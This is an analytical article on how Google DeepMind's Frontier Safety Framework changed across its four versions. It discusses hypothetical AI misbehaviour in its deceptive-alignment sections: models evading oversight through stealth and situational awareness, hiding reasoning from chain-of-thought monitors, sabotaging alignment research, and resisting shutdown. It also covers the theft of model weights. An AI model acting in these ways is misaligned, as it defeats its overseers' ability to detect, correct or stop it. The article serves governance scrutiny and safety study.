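# What Google DeepMind Said It Learned from the First Version of Its Frontier Safety Framework

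## The first framework and its three revisions

Google DeepMind, the artificial intelligence laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models, has a set of rules called the *Frontier Safety Framework* for detecting dangerous capabilities in its most powerful models and responding to them. The company published the first version on 17 May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. It has credited the revisions to new research, work with outside experts and its experience of applying the rules. Readers can check that account mainly by comparing the four versions, because DeepMind has published very little about what happened between them.

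Other developers have similar documents. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. These documents describe how a developer will evaluate its models for severe risks and reduce those risks through information security, safeguards on released products and internal accountability. The first appeared in September 2023, and companies wrote the early ones voluntarily. DeepMind was the third frontier developer (a developer of the most capable models) to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), by a researcher at GovAI, a centre for the study of AI governance.

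DeepMind drew the design from an approach then called Responsible Capability Scaling, citing the British government, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI as sources and thanking METR for its expertise. A developer that follows the approach decides in advance which capabilities would make a model dangerous without extra protection. It then sets up tests to detect when a model acquires them, prepares the protections before they are needed, and brings in outside parties where that seems appropriate.

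### What version 1.0 contained

The first version was seven pages long. It centered on critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model "may pose heightened risk" if the developer takes no measures against it; the current text specifies a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a level in a domain such as biosecurity, DeepMind's researchers worked out the main ways a model could cause harm there and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. They included any capabilities a model could gain from foreseeable fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) and scaffolding (software around the model that lets it use tools or work through long tasks).

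DeepMind chose four domains and defined seven levels.

| Domain | Critical capability level | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy level 1 | Acquire resources on its own and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Biosecurity | Bio amateur enablement level 1 | Significantly help a non-expert to develop known biological threats |
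| Biosecurity | Bio expert enablement level 1 | Significantly help an expert to develop new biological threats that could cause a high-severity incident |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy level 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber enablement level 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting national infrastructure |
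| Machine learning research and development (R&D) | Machine Learning R&D level 1 | Significantly accelerate AI research at a leading laboratory, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
| Machine learning R&D | Machine Learning R&D level 2 | Fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

DeepMind's reasons for the levels differ more than you would expect from their names. The cyber autonomy level covers attacks that people with modest skills can already carry out, and DeepMind was concerned about their cost and scale. The cyber enablement level covers attacks that currently require expertise at every stage. In biosecurity, DeepMind set the amateur level because non-experts lack the knowledge to carry out many known threats, while the expert level concerns discoveries that could make a very small class of biological agents worse.

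In almost every row, the danger comes from a person who misuses the model. This includes autonomy level 1, where DeepMind wrote that a model could pose large and unpredictable risks "if misused", although the description seems at first to be about a model escaping its owner's control. The research levels are a partial exception. DeepMind feared that careless handling could put powerful AI development into malicious hands, but *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), the announcement that accompanied version 1.0, also mentioned a rapid escalation of AI capabilities that nobody could manage. DeepMind mentioned a model that works against its own developers only in the list of future work at the end.

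DeepMind planned early warning evaluations because a test that detects a capability after the model has acquired it comes too late. The pass mark was set low enough that a model would pass before it reached the critical level. A pass meant that the model might reach that level before the next round of tests. DeepMind planned to space the rounds by growth in computing power and by months of fine-tuning. The gap between the pass mark and the critical level was the safety buffer. Later versions of the framework call the result that triggers the warning the alert threshold.

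DeepMind had some experience with such tests before it published the first version of the framework. Dragan and colleagues reported that its frontier safety team had already built a suite of evaluations, mainly for language models acting as autonomous agents, and had tried it on the company's best models. The same research covered ways to estimate how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, along with predictions from expert forecasters. What DeepMind already knew from this work doesn't count as something it learned from the first version.

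Once a model passed the tests, DeepMind would write a response plan based on the level and the results. If a model passed them before the protections were ready, DeepMind would choose whether to put further deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

The framework had two sets of protections, each arranged in levels. The security levels were meant to prevent exfiltration, the theft or unauthorised copying of model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run the model and remove most of its safeguards. Level 0 was ordinary industry practice: multi-factor authentication, basic access controls and red-team tests, in which friendly testers play the attacker. Level 1 limited access to the raw weights of the most valuable models and kept development models separate from those in production.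 At level 2, nobody outside the core research team could access the weights alone, with exceptions for business need. Level 3 restricted access to hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging. At level 4, people would generally have no access to the weights, which would be kept behind specialised hardware that even a well-funded attacker would find difficult to break.

DeepMind gave rough equivalents for these levels on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. RAND's scale runs from SL1 to SL5, with defences at higher levels expected to withstand stronger attackers. DeepMind estimated that its own level 1 was about equal to RAND's SL3 and its level 4 to SL5, so the two sets of numbers are easy to confuse.

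The deployment levels covered attempts to draw a dangerous capability out of a released model through ordinary use. Level 0 meant general safety training and filters. At level 1, DeepMind would aim the industry's usual safeguards at the specific capability and have red teams test them periodically. Level 2 required a safety case, which is a reviewable, evidence-based argument that a model's severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. DeepMind would set a target for how robust the safeguards had to be and release the model only after a red team had shown that they met it. Level 3 required high confidence that nobody could reach the capability at all. The company acknowledged that the technical means for this were "currently an open research problem".

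The document did not link the thresholds to the ladders. A reader who knew that a model had reached the bio amateur level could not tell whether its weights needed security level 1 or 4. DeepMind listed matching the two as future work, to follow once it better understood the risks and the settings in which it would deploy its models.

### A pilot, and the complaint against it

DeepMind called the framework "exploratory", said it was piloting the ideas, and expected the text to "evolve substantially". Dragan and colleagues said the changes would be driven by lessons from implementation, a deeper understanding of AI risks and evaluations, and collaboration with industry, academia and government. The company aimed to have the first version fully in place by early 2025, well before it expected the risks to materialise.

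The list of future work shows what DeepMind already thought was missing in May 2024. The company wanted more precise models of each risk, forecasts of when its models would reach each level, and better elicitation, meaning methods for drawing out a model's full capabilities so that tests do not underestimate them. It said that misaligned AI, meaning systems that act adversarially against humans, might need new evaluations and controls. Chemical, radiological and nuclear risks were candidates for inclusion, and DeepMind was already running evaluations for them. It also raised the possibility of higher thresholds in the existing domains. It was exploring when to alert outside bodies that a model had met an evaluation threshold, and how to involve independent third parties in its assessments.

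Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks what AI companies do and promise on safety, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quickly criticized the document as inadequate. A central complaint was that DeepMind had described plans more than it had made commitments.

The wording supports the complaint. DeepMind was "aiming to" evaluate its models at certain intervals. It would define the evaluations later and formulate a response plan when one was needed. The early 2025 deadline was also an aim. Even the sentence about putting work on hold gave DeepMind an alternative. In 2025, an outsider would have struggled to find a commitment that the company could have broken.

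There is a decent reply to this, at least for 2024. A company that has not yet done the research cannot honestly promise a particular safeguard for a particular capability, and promising the wrong one early might do harm by fixing attention on it. DeepMind was open about the gaps. But the reply depends on the pilot ending, and looser language has persisted well past the date set for that. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still reserves the company's right to change its approach as it gains experience. The GovAI researcher points out that the new governance section leaves open who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), Mowshowitz similarly writes that the major laboratories' practical decisions have seemed reasonable to him so far, "but no one is willing to commit to anything".

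### The three revisions

| Version | Date | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Four domains, seven critical capability levels, and two ladders of protection with no assignment to particular levels |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | A recommended security level for each critical level, a safety-case procedure for release, and a first approach to deceptive alignment |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A critical level for harmful manipulation, further protocols for misalignment, and safety cases for some internal uses |
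| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Tracked capability levels, stronger recommended security for misuse risks, and a merger of misalignment with machine learning R&D |

Version 2.0 added the missing connection between thresholds and protections, at least for security. It replaced the deployment ladder with a procedure in which DeepMind would prepare safeguards and a safety case for any model that reached a critical level for misuse, and would make the model generally available only if the appropriate corporate body approved the case. Version 2.0 also addressed deceptive alignment, the company's term at the time for the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. It set two thresholds, called instrumental reasoning levels, for models capable enough to do this.

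In version 3.0, DeepMind added harmful manipulation, meaning the misuse of a model to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, resulting in severe harm. It also referred to misalignment instead of deceptive alignment, and linked much of its discussion of misalignment to models that can speed up AI research. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), who announced this version in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, also extended safety-case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced research capabilities.

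The two tracked capability levels in version 3.1 sit below the critical ones and cover harm that is significant but not severe. One is for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, and the other is for a model's stealth and awareness of its situation. Reaching a tracked level triggers its own assessment, in proportion to the smaller harm, while an alert threshold only signals that a model is getting close to a critical level. The current text also allows DeepMind to consider marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what other available models already make possible. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, DeepMind can count that in favour of releasing its own.

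Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counted four versions of the framework in 23 months and found that version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026. It is also the last entry in the dated list on Google DeepMind's website. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still assessed the company's new model against critical and tracked levels, as version 3.1 prescribes. No later version was known by early December 2026.

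### What DeepMind published about its reasons

DeepMind appears not to have published a separate review of how the first version worked in practice. Its public account of what it learned consists of blog announcements, a log of changes and some footnotes.

The announcement of version 2.0 explains the most. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind wrote that it had worked with experts in industry, academia and government since the first version, and had applied the framework in evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. It said it had revised the framework "as a result of this work", and gave a short reason for each of the main changes. For example, it recommended especially high security for models that can automate AI research because the uncontrolled spread of such models could leave society unable to manage the pace of development. It adopted the new release procedure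 because it believed that "all critical capabilities warrant this thorough mitigation process". These are real reasons, but somebody could have given them in May 2024, and DeepMind did not say which test, incident or conversation had prompted the changes.

For version 3.0, Flynn and colleagues wrote that the company had "incorporated lessons learned from implementing previous versions", along with evolving best practices in the field, but they named none of the lessons. DeepMind announced version 3.1 in a few lines added to the announcement of 3.0, and the GovAI researcher remarks that 3.1 was the only version without a press release. Those lines give only the purpose of the tracked levels, which is to spot less extreme risks sooner. The document's change log has six entries, three of which Rijo classes as editorial. In the entry on the stronger security level, DeepMind mentions protection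 against insiders and non-state attackers, which again explains the measure's purpose but not what prompted it.

The footnotes are more specific, though narrow. One in version 3.1 explains that Google DeepMind follows the goals of RAND's security levels but not the concrete measures listed beside them, because RAND warns against treating those measures as a complete standard. This reason comes from reading RAND's report and gives little information about what happened when DeepMind tried to secure its models.

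A fuller retrospective may well exist inside the company. In version 3.1, DeepMind commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year, using evaluation results and its record of adherence to assess whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The assessment goes to the appropriate corporate governance bodies, but the section on updates includes no commitment to publish it.

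### How to tell learning from repositioning

A company can change its rules because it has learned something about the risk, or because of competition, regulation or reputation, which is repositioning. The two look much the same from outside, and a company has good reason to describe both as learning. Four questions help distinguish them.

*Does DeepMind name an observation?* This could be a test result, a failed safeguard, an unexpected behaviour in a Gemini model, or a research finding by someone else. A general reference to lessons or best practices would not count, because it fits any change. The lack of a named observation proves little, since a company may have sound reasons to keep quiet about weaknesses in its security or about tests for biological weapons, but the reader then has to take the claim on trust.

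The list of future work helps show what was new after May 2024. By then, DeepMind had already named misalignment as a gap and begun evaluating chemical, radiological and nuclear capabilities. The appearance of these subjects in later versions therefore shows only that the company was carrying out a plan. Anything it learned about them has to be in the details, such as where it set the threshold and which safeguards it thought would work. Version 1.0 does not mention harmful manipulation, so its later addition could itself reflect something learned.

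Whether a change binds the company more or less does not show why the company made it. Good evidence can justify a looser rule if a risk turns out smaller than the company feared, and a company can tighten a rule purely to please a regulator. But a looser commitment lets a developer move faster and spend less, so loosening a rule without citing an observation to support the change deserves more suspicion than an unexplained tightening.

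*Would an outside deadline or rule explain the change equally well?* Version 1.0 appeared in the same month as the Seoul summit, where sixteen companies promised to publish such policies. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that DeepMind announced version 2.0 a week before another international summit, in Paris. By 2026 there was also law to consider, and the GovAI researcher finds that version 3.1 makes it easier to see how Google is putting some of its regulatory obligations into practice. A deadline usually explains a document's date better than its contents. A legal duty can explain the contents too, particularly when the new wording closely follows the rule's.

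The answers will often support more than one explanation, and these explanations can all be true. By February 2025, DeepMind had just used the framework on Gemini 2.0, its early 2025 target for having the first version in place had arrived, and governments were about to meet in Paris. Any of these would explain a new version that month. The summit could have set the date, while some changes could have come from the work on Gemini and others from the 2024 list. Judging version 2.0 as a whole would hide these differences, so it makes more sense to ask the questions about each change separately.

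## Deceptive alignment and loss of control

DeepMind has changed its rules on the risk of people losing control of an AI system in every revision of the framework. In May 2024, the closest it had to a threshold for this risk was Autonomy level 1, which it deleted nine months later. It introduced two levels for models able to undermine human control, then reduced both to illustrations in September 2025. In April 2026, it brought one back as a tracked level and left the other out. DeepMind explained some of these changes. For others, the best guide to its thinking is a paper its safety researchers published in April 2025.

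### The end of the Autonomy threshold

Google DeepMind worried that a model at Autonomy level 1, able to pay for and run copies of itself, could adapt to many kinds of harmful activity, and that a shortage of money or computers would not limit it for long. The company was considering misuse by people, and thought the activity would be especially hard to contain if "well-equipped bad actors" supported it.

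Version 2.0 has no Autonomy domain. In a footnote, Google DeepMind split the old threshold into two parts. It wrote that "our misalignment section", the new section on deceptive alignment, now covered most of the advanced risk. The other part was the risk of a person misusing a self-sustaining model. The company's threat models, its detailed accounts of how harm could occur, suggested that such a model would need no heightened safeguards on release and that security at about RAND's SL2 would be adequate.

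The footnote comes closer than most of DeepMind's explanations to identifying something the company had learned, because it reports a changed view of the size of a risk. In version 1.0, DeepMind had warned of large and unpredictable risks from misuse of such a model. After more analysis, it thought the lowest level of security it recommended for any critical level would be enough. But DeepMind did not describe the threat models or explain what had changed in them, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

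Autonomy level 1 was about what a model could do in the outside world, while the levels in version 2.0 are about whether a model could evade the people overseeing it. A model might copy itself openly because a user told it to, and a model that could never rent a server might still mislead the engineers who rely on it. Since February 2025, no threshold in the framework has dealt specifically with a model openly copying itself.

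*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) helps to explain why DeepMind was willing to divide the threshold. The paper sets out the company's plan for severe risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It groups risks by the protection each one needs, which splits loss of control into three categories. Deliberately setting a system loose counts as misuse, because the defences against it resemble those against terrorists who use AI to develop weapons. A system escaping control when nobody intended it counts as misalignment. People gradually handing over so much that they lose control counts as a structural risk, which is outside the paper's scope.

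Seen this way, the Autonomy threshold mixed two problems that have different remedies. The paper appeared two months after version 2.0, so it cannot have prompted the footnote. But it is still fair evidence of how the framework's developers were thinking, because Rohin Shah and Lewis Ho worked on both the paper and the first two versions of the framework.

### Two levels of instrumental reasoning

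Google DeepMind did not say how likely deceptive alignment was and presented the new section as preparation for the possibility. The two thresholds concern instrumental reasoning, which is working out what steps would serve a goal. A capable model with a goal that its developers did not intend might work out that avoiding their notice would serve that goal.

DeepMind broke the danger down into two abilities. Situational awareness is the ability to "work out and use relevant details of its deployment setting", which might include whether anyone reviews the model's output. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 when it has enough of both abilities that, without additional protections, DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It reaches Level 2 when DeepMind cannot rule this out even if it monitors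 what the model writes, including its working notes.

Neither definition depends on the model's aims, so a perfectly honest model would reach Level 1 if it were capable enough. Flynn and colleagues later described the levels, misleadingly, as warnings of when a model "starts to think deceptively".

For Level 1, DeepMind proposed an automated monitor that would read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. The monitor would be used in high-stakes deployments to look for signs that the model was using its reasoning illicitly. DeepMind said it believed this was an effective mitigation.

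It also said that a developer's safety case, the argument that a model is safe, had to hold "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control". Showing that the model seems well behaved is therefore not enough. While a model is below Level 1, the developer can argue that it is incapable of substantially undermining control. Above Level 1, the developer has to argue instead that automated monitoring would catch any malicious behaviour. DeepMind proposed to check the monitoring with tests called control evaluations.

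DeepMind defined Level 2 as the point at which the argument from monitoring fails too. The threshold therefore depends on the quality of the monitor as well as on the model. A better monitor would raise it, and a model that stopped writing down its reasoning might cross it without becoming more capable.

The definition also means that DeepMind had no argument for the safety of a model at Level 2. In the table of mitigations, the entry for that level is "Future work". The closest thing to an instruction is a general passage on response plans, where DeepMind wrote that its plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" if the available protections might not be enough. This allowed DeepMind to pause work on a Level 2 model but did not commit it to doing so.

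Shah and colleagues show why it had nothing better to put in the table. They list four kinds of argument that a model is safe from misalignment, and version 2.0 uses two of them:

| Argument | What the developer claims | Main difficulty, according to Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause severe harm even if it tried | Suits current models but "may stop applying soon" |
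| Supervision | People would notice harmful outputs and correct them in time | AI monitors may themselves be misaligned and fail to report what they see |
| Incentives | Training has led the model to pursue the intended goal | The model may meet situations in use that training did not cover |
| Understanding | Analysis of the finished model shows that its outputs will be safe | Researchers are far from being able to do this |

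If monitoring failed, a developer would have to rely on incentives or understanding, and in April 2025 neither was ready to take its place. Shah and colleagues also warn against using a monitor's findings to train the model, because the model might learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it, which would make the monitor unreliable.

DeepMind was already aware of this subject when it published version 1.0, which listed it as future work and mentioned "control mitigations". The paper that DeepMind cites for control evaluations dates from December 2023, five months before that version came out. Version 2.0 added two thresholds and a judgement that reading a model's reasoning would be enough for a while. The company thanked Apollo Research and Redwood Research, two organisations that study deception and control in AI systems, for their input, but did not say what either had contributed.

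### Version 3.0: illustrative levels and internal deployment

In September 2025, Google DeepMind kept both definitions almost word for word but headed the section "Misalignment (Exploratory Approach)" and called its contents "illustrative only". It now described monitoring, which it had called an effective mitigation in February, as "one possible mitigation". In the table of mitigations, it now wrote that a monitor "may be applied", and only in high-stakes internal deployments.

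That last change is smaller than it looks. In version 2.0, DeepMind had already written in the main text that monitoring "may be applied", and had described the section as exploratory in the introduction. Only the table listed the measure without qualification, so a reader could have taken it as either a commitment or an option, depending on the page.

Version 3.0 also dropped the two arguments for safety, the control evaluations and the standard that a safety case should hold even against a model trying to undermine control. DeepMind said it set no explicit criteria for acceptable risk for the levels in the misalignment section because it intended them as illustrations. It recommended no security level for them and left misalignment off its list of identified risk domains. Nothing in the misalignment section would have obliged the company to act if a model had reached Level 1 that autumn.

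DeepMind gave the "nascency" of its approach as the reason. That explains the caution but not the change between February and September, since the approach was surely no newer by September.

Version 3.0 contains no threshold for resisting shutdown, and its thresholds for undermining human control had recently become illustrations. The public announcement gave a different impression. In it, Flynn and colleagues wrote that DeepMind had "expanded" the framework to address future models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Axios emphasized the same theme in its headline, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

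The expansion was in the thresholds for machine learning R&D, which DeepMind had treated mainly as a matter of misuse in the first two versions. In version 3.0 it added that a model able to speed up AI research may be better at undermining human control, and that developers will be tempted to use it more widely, which increases the risk. Flynn and colleagues gave a similar account, citing the model's potential for "undirected action" and the likelihood that companies would build it into their own development work.

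As a result, DeepMind began requiring safety cases in more situations. Version 2.0 required a review of the safety case for a misuse level only before a model became generally available. That suits biological threats, where the danger comes from members of the public who gain access, but a model that helps build its successors can do damage without ever leaving the company. From September 2025, a model at one of the research levels needed an approved safety case before an external release and before any large-scale internal deployment.

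DeepMind said the safety case could rest on safeguards such as limits on what the model can do, monitoring with escalation, audits, and training to align the model. The company would then assess whether outside attackers "or the model in question" could get around them. It could also consider how often similar models had misbehaved. The duty to make a safety case did not cover further development, so DeepMind could continue to train a model without one.

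Version 1.0, from May 2024, already included a deployment level with automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments, to guard against inappropriate access by staff. DeepMind dropped its deployment levels in version 2.0, in February 2025, and the framework stopped covering internal deployment for misuse. In September 2025, DeepMind introduced a stronger procedure for internal deployment, which also treated the model itself as a possible source of harm.

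Shah and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this. They expect researchers to use AI systems to help align later, more capable ones. An aligned model would try its best at that work, but a misaligned model might not, and could sabotage the research even if other defences kept it from causing severe harm. Sabotage would be hard to detect because there is no reliable answer to check novel research against.

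DeepMind also links the rule to the paper in version 3.0, where a footnote to the list of safeguards refers readers to the paper's chapter on misalignment. The change in wording from deception to misalignment fits the paper as well. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, which is broader than deception because it includes cases where the system hides nothing.

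### Version 3.1: one level tracked, one level missing

In April 2026, Google DeepMind merged misalignment and machine learning R&D into a single domain. The old Level 1 returned as the Stealth and Situational Awareness tracked capability level. Set side by side, the definitions show how little the wording changed once the Autonomy threshold had gone:

| Version | Threshold | Key words of the definition | Standing |
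|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Autonomy level 1 | "run and sustain additional copies of itself" | Critical level, for misuse |
| 2.0 | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | Critical level, with monitoring as the mitigation |
| 2.0 | Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 | "cannot detect or rule out the risk", even with monitoring | Critical level, with no mitigation yet |
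| 3.0 | Levels 1 and 2 | Almost unchanged | Illustrative, with no criteria for acceptable risk |
| 3.1 | Stealth and Situational Awareness | "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | Tracked level, for significant harm |

DeepMind now uses the wording that marked a heightened risk of severe harm in version 2.0 to mark a risk of significant but not severe harm. It did not explain the change, but its description of the new domain suggests a reason. DeepMind says there that risks from misalignment begin to arise at the tracked level and may become severe once a model can also accelerate or automate AI research.

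That is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with another part of the same document. DeepMind now requires reviews for "high-risk" internal deployments, whereas version 3.0 referred to large-scale ones. It defines high-risk deployments as internal uses that could enable severe threat scenarios, such as automating AI research or building internal security infrastructure. A stealthy model working on Google's security systems might therefore contribute to severe harm even if it isn't very good at AI research.

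The change from "large-scale" to "high-risk" is an improvement in other respects. DeepMind had never defined large scale, and the size of a deployment is a poor guide to its danger. The new wording covers a few engineers using a model to work on security infrastructure, but not thousands of employees using one to draft emails. However, it leaves Google to decide which uses are high-risk.

The tracked level restores concrete commitments that version 3.0 lacked. When a model reaches it, DeepMind says it will periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk, including the risk from high-risk internal use. It will apply further safeguards, such as chain-of-thought monitoring, if it finds the internal risk unacceptable without them. The level also has criteria for acceptable risk, which its illustrative predecessor lacked.

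The position is weaker than in version 2.0. DeepMind requires a full safety case and sets alert thresholds only for critical levels. The tracked level calls for a residual risk assessment instead of a safety case. DeepMind recommends no particular level of security and only has to judge its existing level adequate.

DeepMind can now also accept the risk if it judges a model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would lead to significant harm through misalignment. In version 2.0, the safety argument had to hold even if the model was trying to undermine control.

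One argument for this is that two equally capable models can behave very differently, and a developer that ignores the difference will spend as much effort guarding against the reliable one as the less reliable one. But a model at this level can, by definition, work out details of its situation and get around basic oversight, so its good behaviour under observation is weaker evidence of reliability than the same behaviour from a less capable model. Shah and colleagues recognised this problem in April 2025. They wrote that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might be used to detect misaligned systems that pass tests by appearing aligned, but that the field had not yet made this possible. DeepMind did not say in version 3.1 what had improved since.

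*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher's review of the new version, welcomes tracked levels because they let a company manage risks earlier. The new level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk does this, but the one for stealth does so less, because it is set exactly where Level 1 was in February 2025. The review calls the stealth level's definition "notably vague", finds it unclear which evaluations would show whether a model has reached it, and considers it arguably the most important tracked level to get right. The vagueness carries over from the earlier version. Whether DeepMind "cannot rule out" an outcome depends partly on how cautious its assessors are, so two careful teams could disagree about the same results.

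### Progress, softening or simplification

DeepMind has made real progress since version 1.0. The current rules require regular assessments once a model is capable of stealth. If a model can speed up AI research, they require a safety case before Google uses it internally for sensitive purposes.

DeepMind called its approach "industry leading" when it announced version 2.0, but the industry's standard is low. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria. In their assessment of how companies treat risks, measures against loss of control scored lowest, with a median of 6 per cent. They cite DeepMind's statement that it was "actively researching approaches" as an example, and criticise Anthropic and OpenAI on similar grounds. They allow that the vagueness of such statements may reflect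 reasonable uncertainty about an open research problem, but it still leaves outsiders unable to judge how prepared a company is.

DeepMind also arguably made a commitment in February 2025 and softened it in September. Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions of the framework and found less specific wording in several places. Their list does not include the downgrading of the instrumental reasoning levels, though it would fit there.

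An innocent explanation in this case is that DeepMind decided it had put a research problem into the framework too soon. Shah and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the framework puts the company's strategy for misuse into practice, while the strategy for misalignment is a separate programme that starts with better oversight. On that view, the levels never fully belonged among the binding thresholds. A less flattering explanation is that criteria for acceptable risk begin to constrain a company only as its models get close to a threshold. DeepMind's published reasons for version 3.0 do not show which explanation is right.

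A preference for thresholds that are easier to apply would explain the move into AI research. DeepMind can observe how much its models speed up its own work, and in version 3.0 it said it might use such information, along with formal evaluations, to judge whether a model had reached a research level. It has no comparable record of whether a model could undermine human control. But the move assumes that misalignment becomes severely dangerous at about the point where models become good at research. The preference also doesn't explain the stealth level, whose definition is as hard to apply as before.

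The evidence that DeepMind learned something is strongest for its extension of safety cases to internal deployment. DeepMind gave a reason specific to the risk, its researchers had worked out the argument five months earlier, and the new rule cites their paper. The evidence is weaker for the removal of the Autonomy domain, because it rests on threat models that DeepMind mentioned but did not describe.

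The removal of Level 2 has no such support. When Google DeepMind announced the levels in February 2025, it said it did not expect automated monitoring to remain sufficient if models became much stronger at instrumental reasoning. It has not since reported that monitoring will remain sufficient for longer than it thought, or that its research has found a replacement. Under version 3.1, DeepMind would have to rely on a risk assessment to discover that its monitoring had failed. In that assessment, it may consider the chance that a model circumvents or subverts the safeguards. Shah and colleagues defend leaving some risks for later by arguing that AI capabilities rarely jump, so researchers should see each danger coming in time to prepare. That defence works only if somebody is watching for a particular sign, and DeepMind removed one such sign, Level 2, without naming another.

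## Security levels for model weights

Most of the framework's safeguards work only while Google runs the model. The monitor that reads a model's reasoning and the filters that block dangerous requests both run on Google's computers, so someone who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere without them. The stolen copy keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but the thief can undo that with further training.

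Stealing a model's weights also spares a thief the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. The company cannot undo the loss. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024.

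A thief can steal an unreleased model, so version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework applies its security condition to further development as well as external release. It requires adequate safeguards against misuse only for external release.

### How RAND defines its levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), according to their resources and skills. Each security level has the same number as the class of attacker it should defeat. To decide which defences belong at each level, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and military takeover, and worked with the experts to estimate how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level where attackers could realistically use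 the method it counters.

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that make copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
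| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 includes them alongside criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment. SL4 and SL5 differ in how much a state wants the model. The leading states can mount an SL4-type operation more than 100 times a year, but they reserve their full effort for a handful of targets. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

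The definitions are also less exact than numbered levels might seem, because they depend on judgement. A system at SL3, for example, "can likely thwart" the attackers in its class. RAND's experts largely agreed on the defences for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 defences would stop everyone, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder the most capable states.

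### From a ladder to recommendations

In version 1.0, DeepMind described its own five security tiers without saying which threshold needed which tier. In version 2.0, it replaced them with RAND's scale and recommended a level for each misuse threshold.

| Threshold | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (biological only in 1.0) | Unassigned | SL2 | SL2 | Security Level 2+ |
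| Cyber autonomy | Unassigned | SL2 | No such threshold | No such threshold |
| Cyber uplift ("enablement" in 1.0) | Unassigned | SL2 | SL2 | Security Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | No such threshold | No such threshold | SL2 | Security Level 2+ |
| Accelerating AI research | Unassigned | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Automating AI research | Unassigned | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |

DeepMind recommends these levels as minimums for the whole industry, and it says its own security may commonly exceed them. In version 3.1, it recommends no particular level for the lower, tracked thresholds.

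The levels for weapons and cyberattacks were lower than a reader of version 1.0 might have expected. Version 1.0 equated Google DeepMind's first tier above ordinary industry practice with about L3 on the scale in RAND's 2023 interim report. If L3 meant roughly what SL3 means now, SL2 is below that tier.

Version 1.0 also hinted at a mapping between security levels and thresholds. For releases that needed a safety case, DeepMind listed its own Security Level 2 (SL2), roughly RAND's L3 to L4, among the protections against improper use by staff. Version 2.0 extended the safety-case procedure to every misuse threshold but recommended only SL2 for three of the five. DeepMind gave reasons for SL2 without mentioning the earlier pairing. Version 1.0 never formally assigned a level to any threshold, so this did not break a commitment, but it makes version 2.0 harder to describe as simply stricter.

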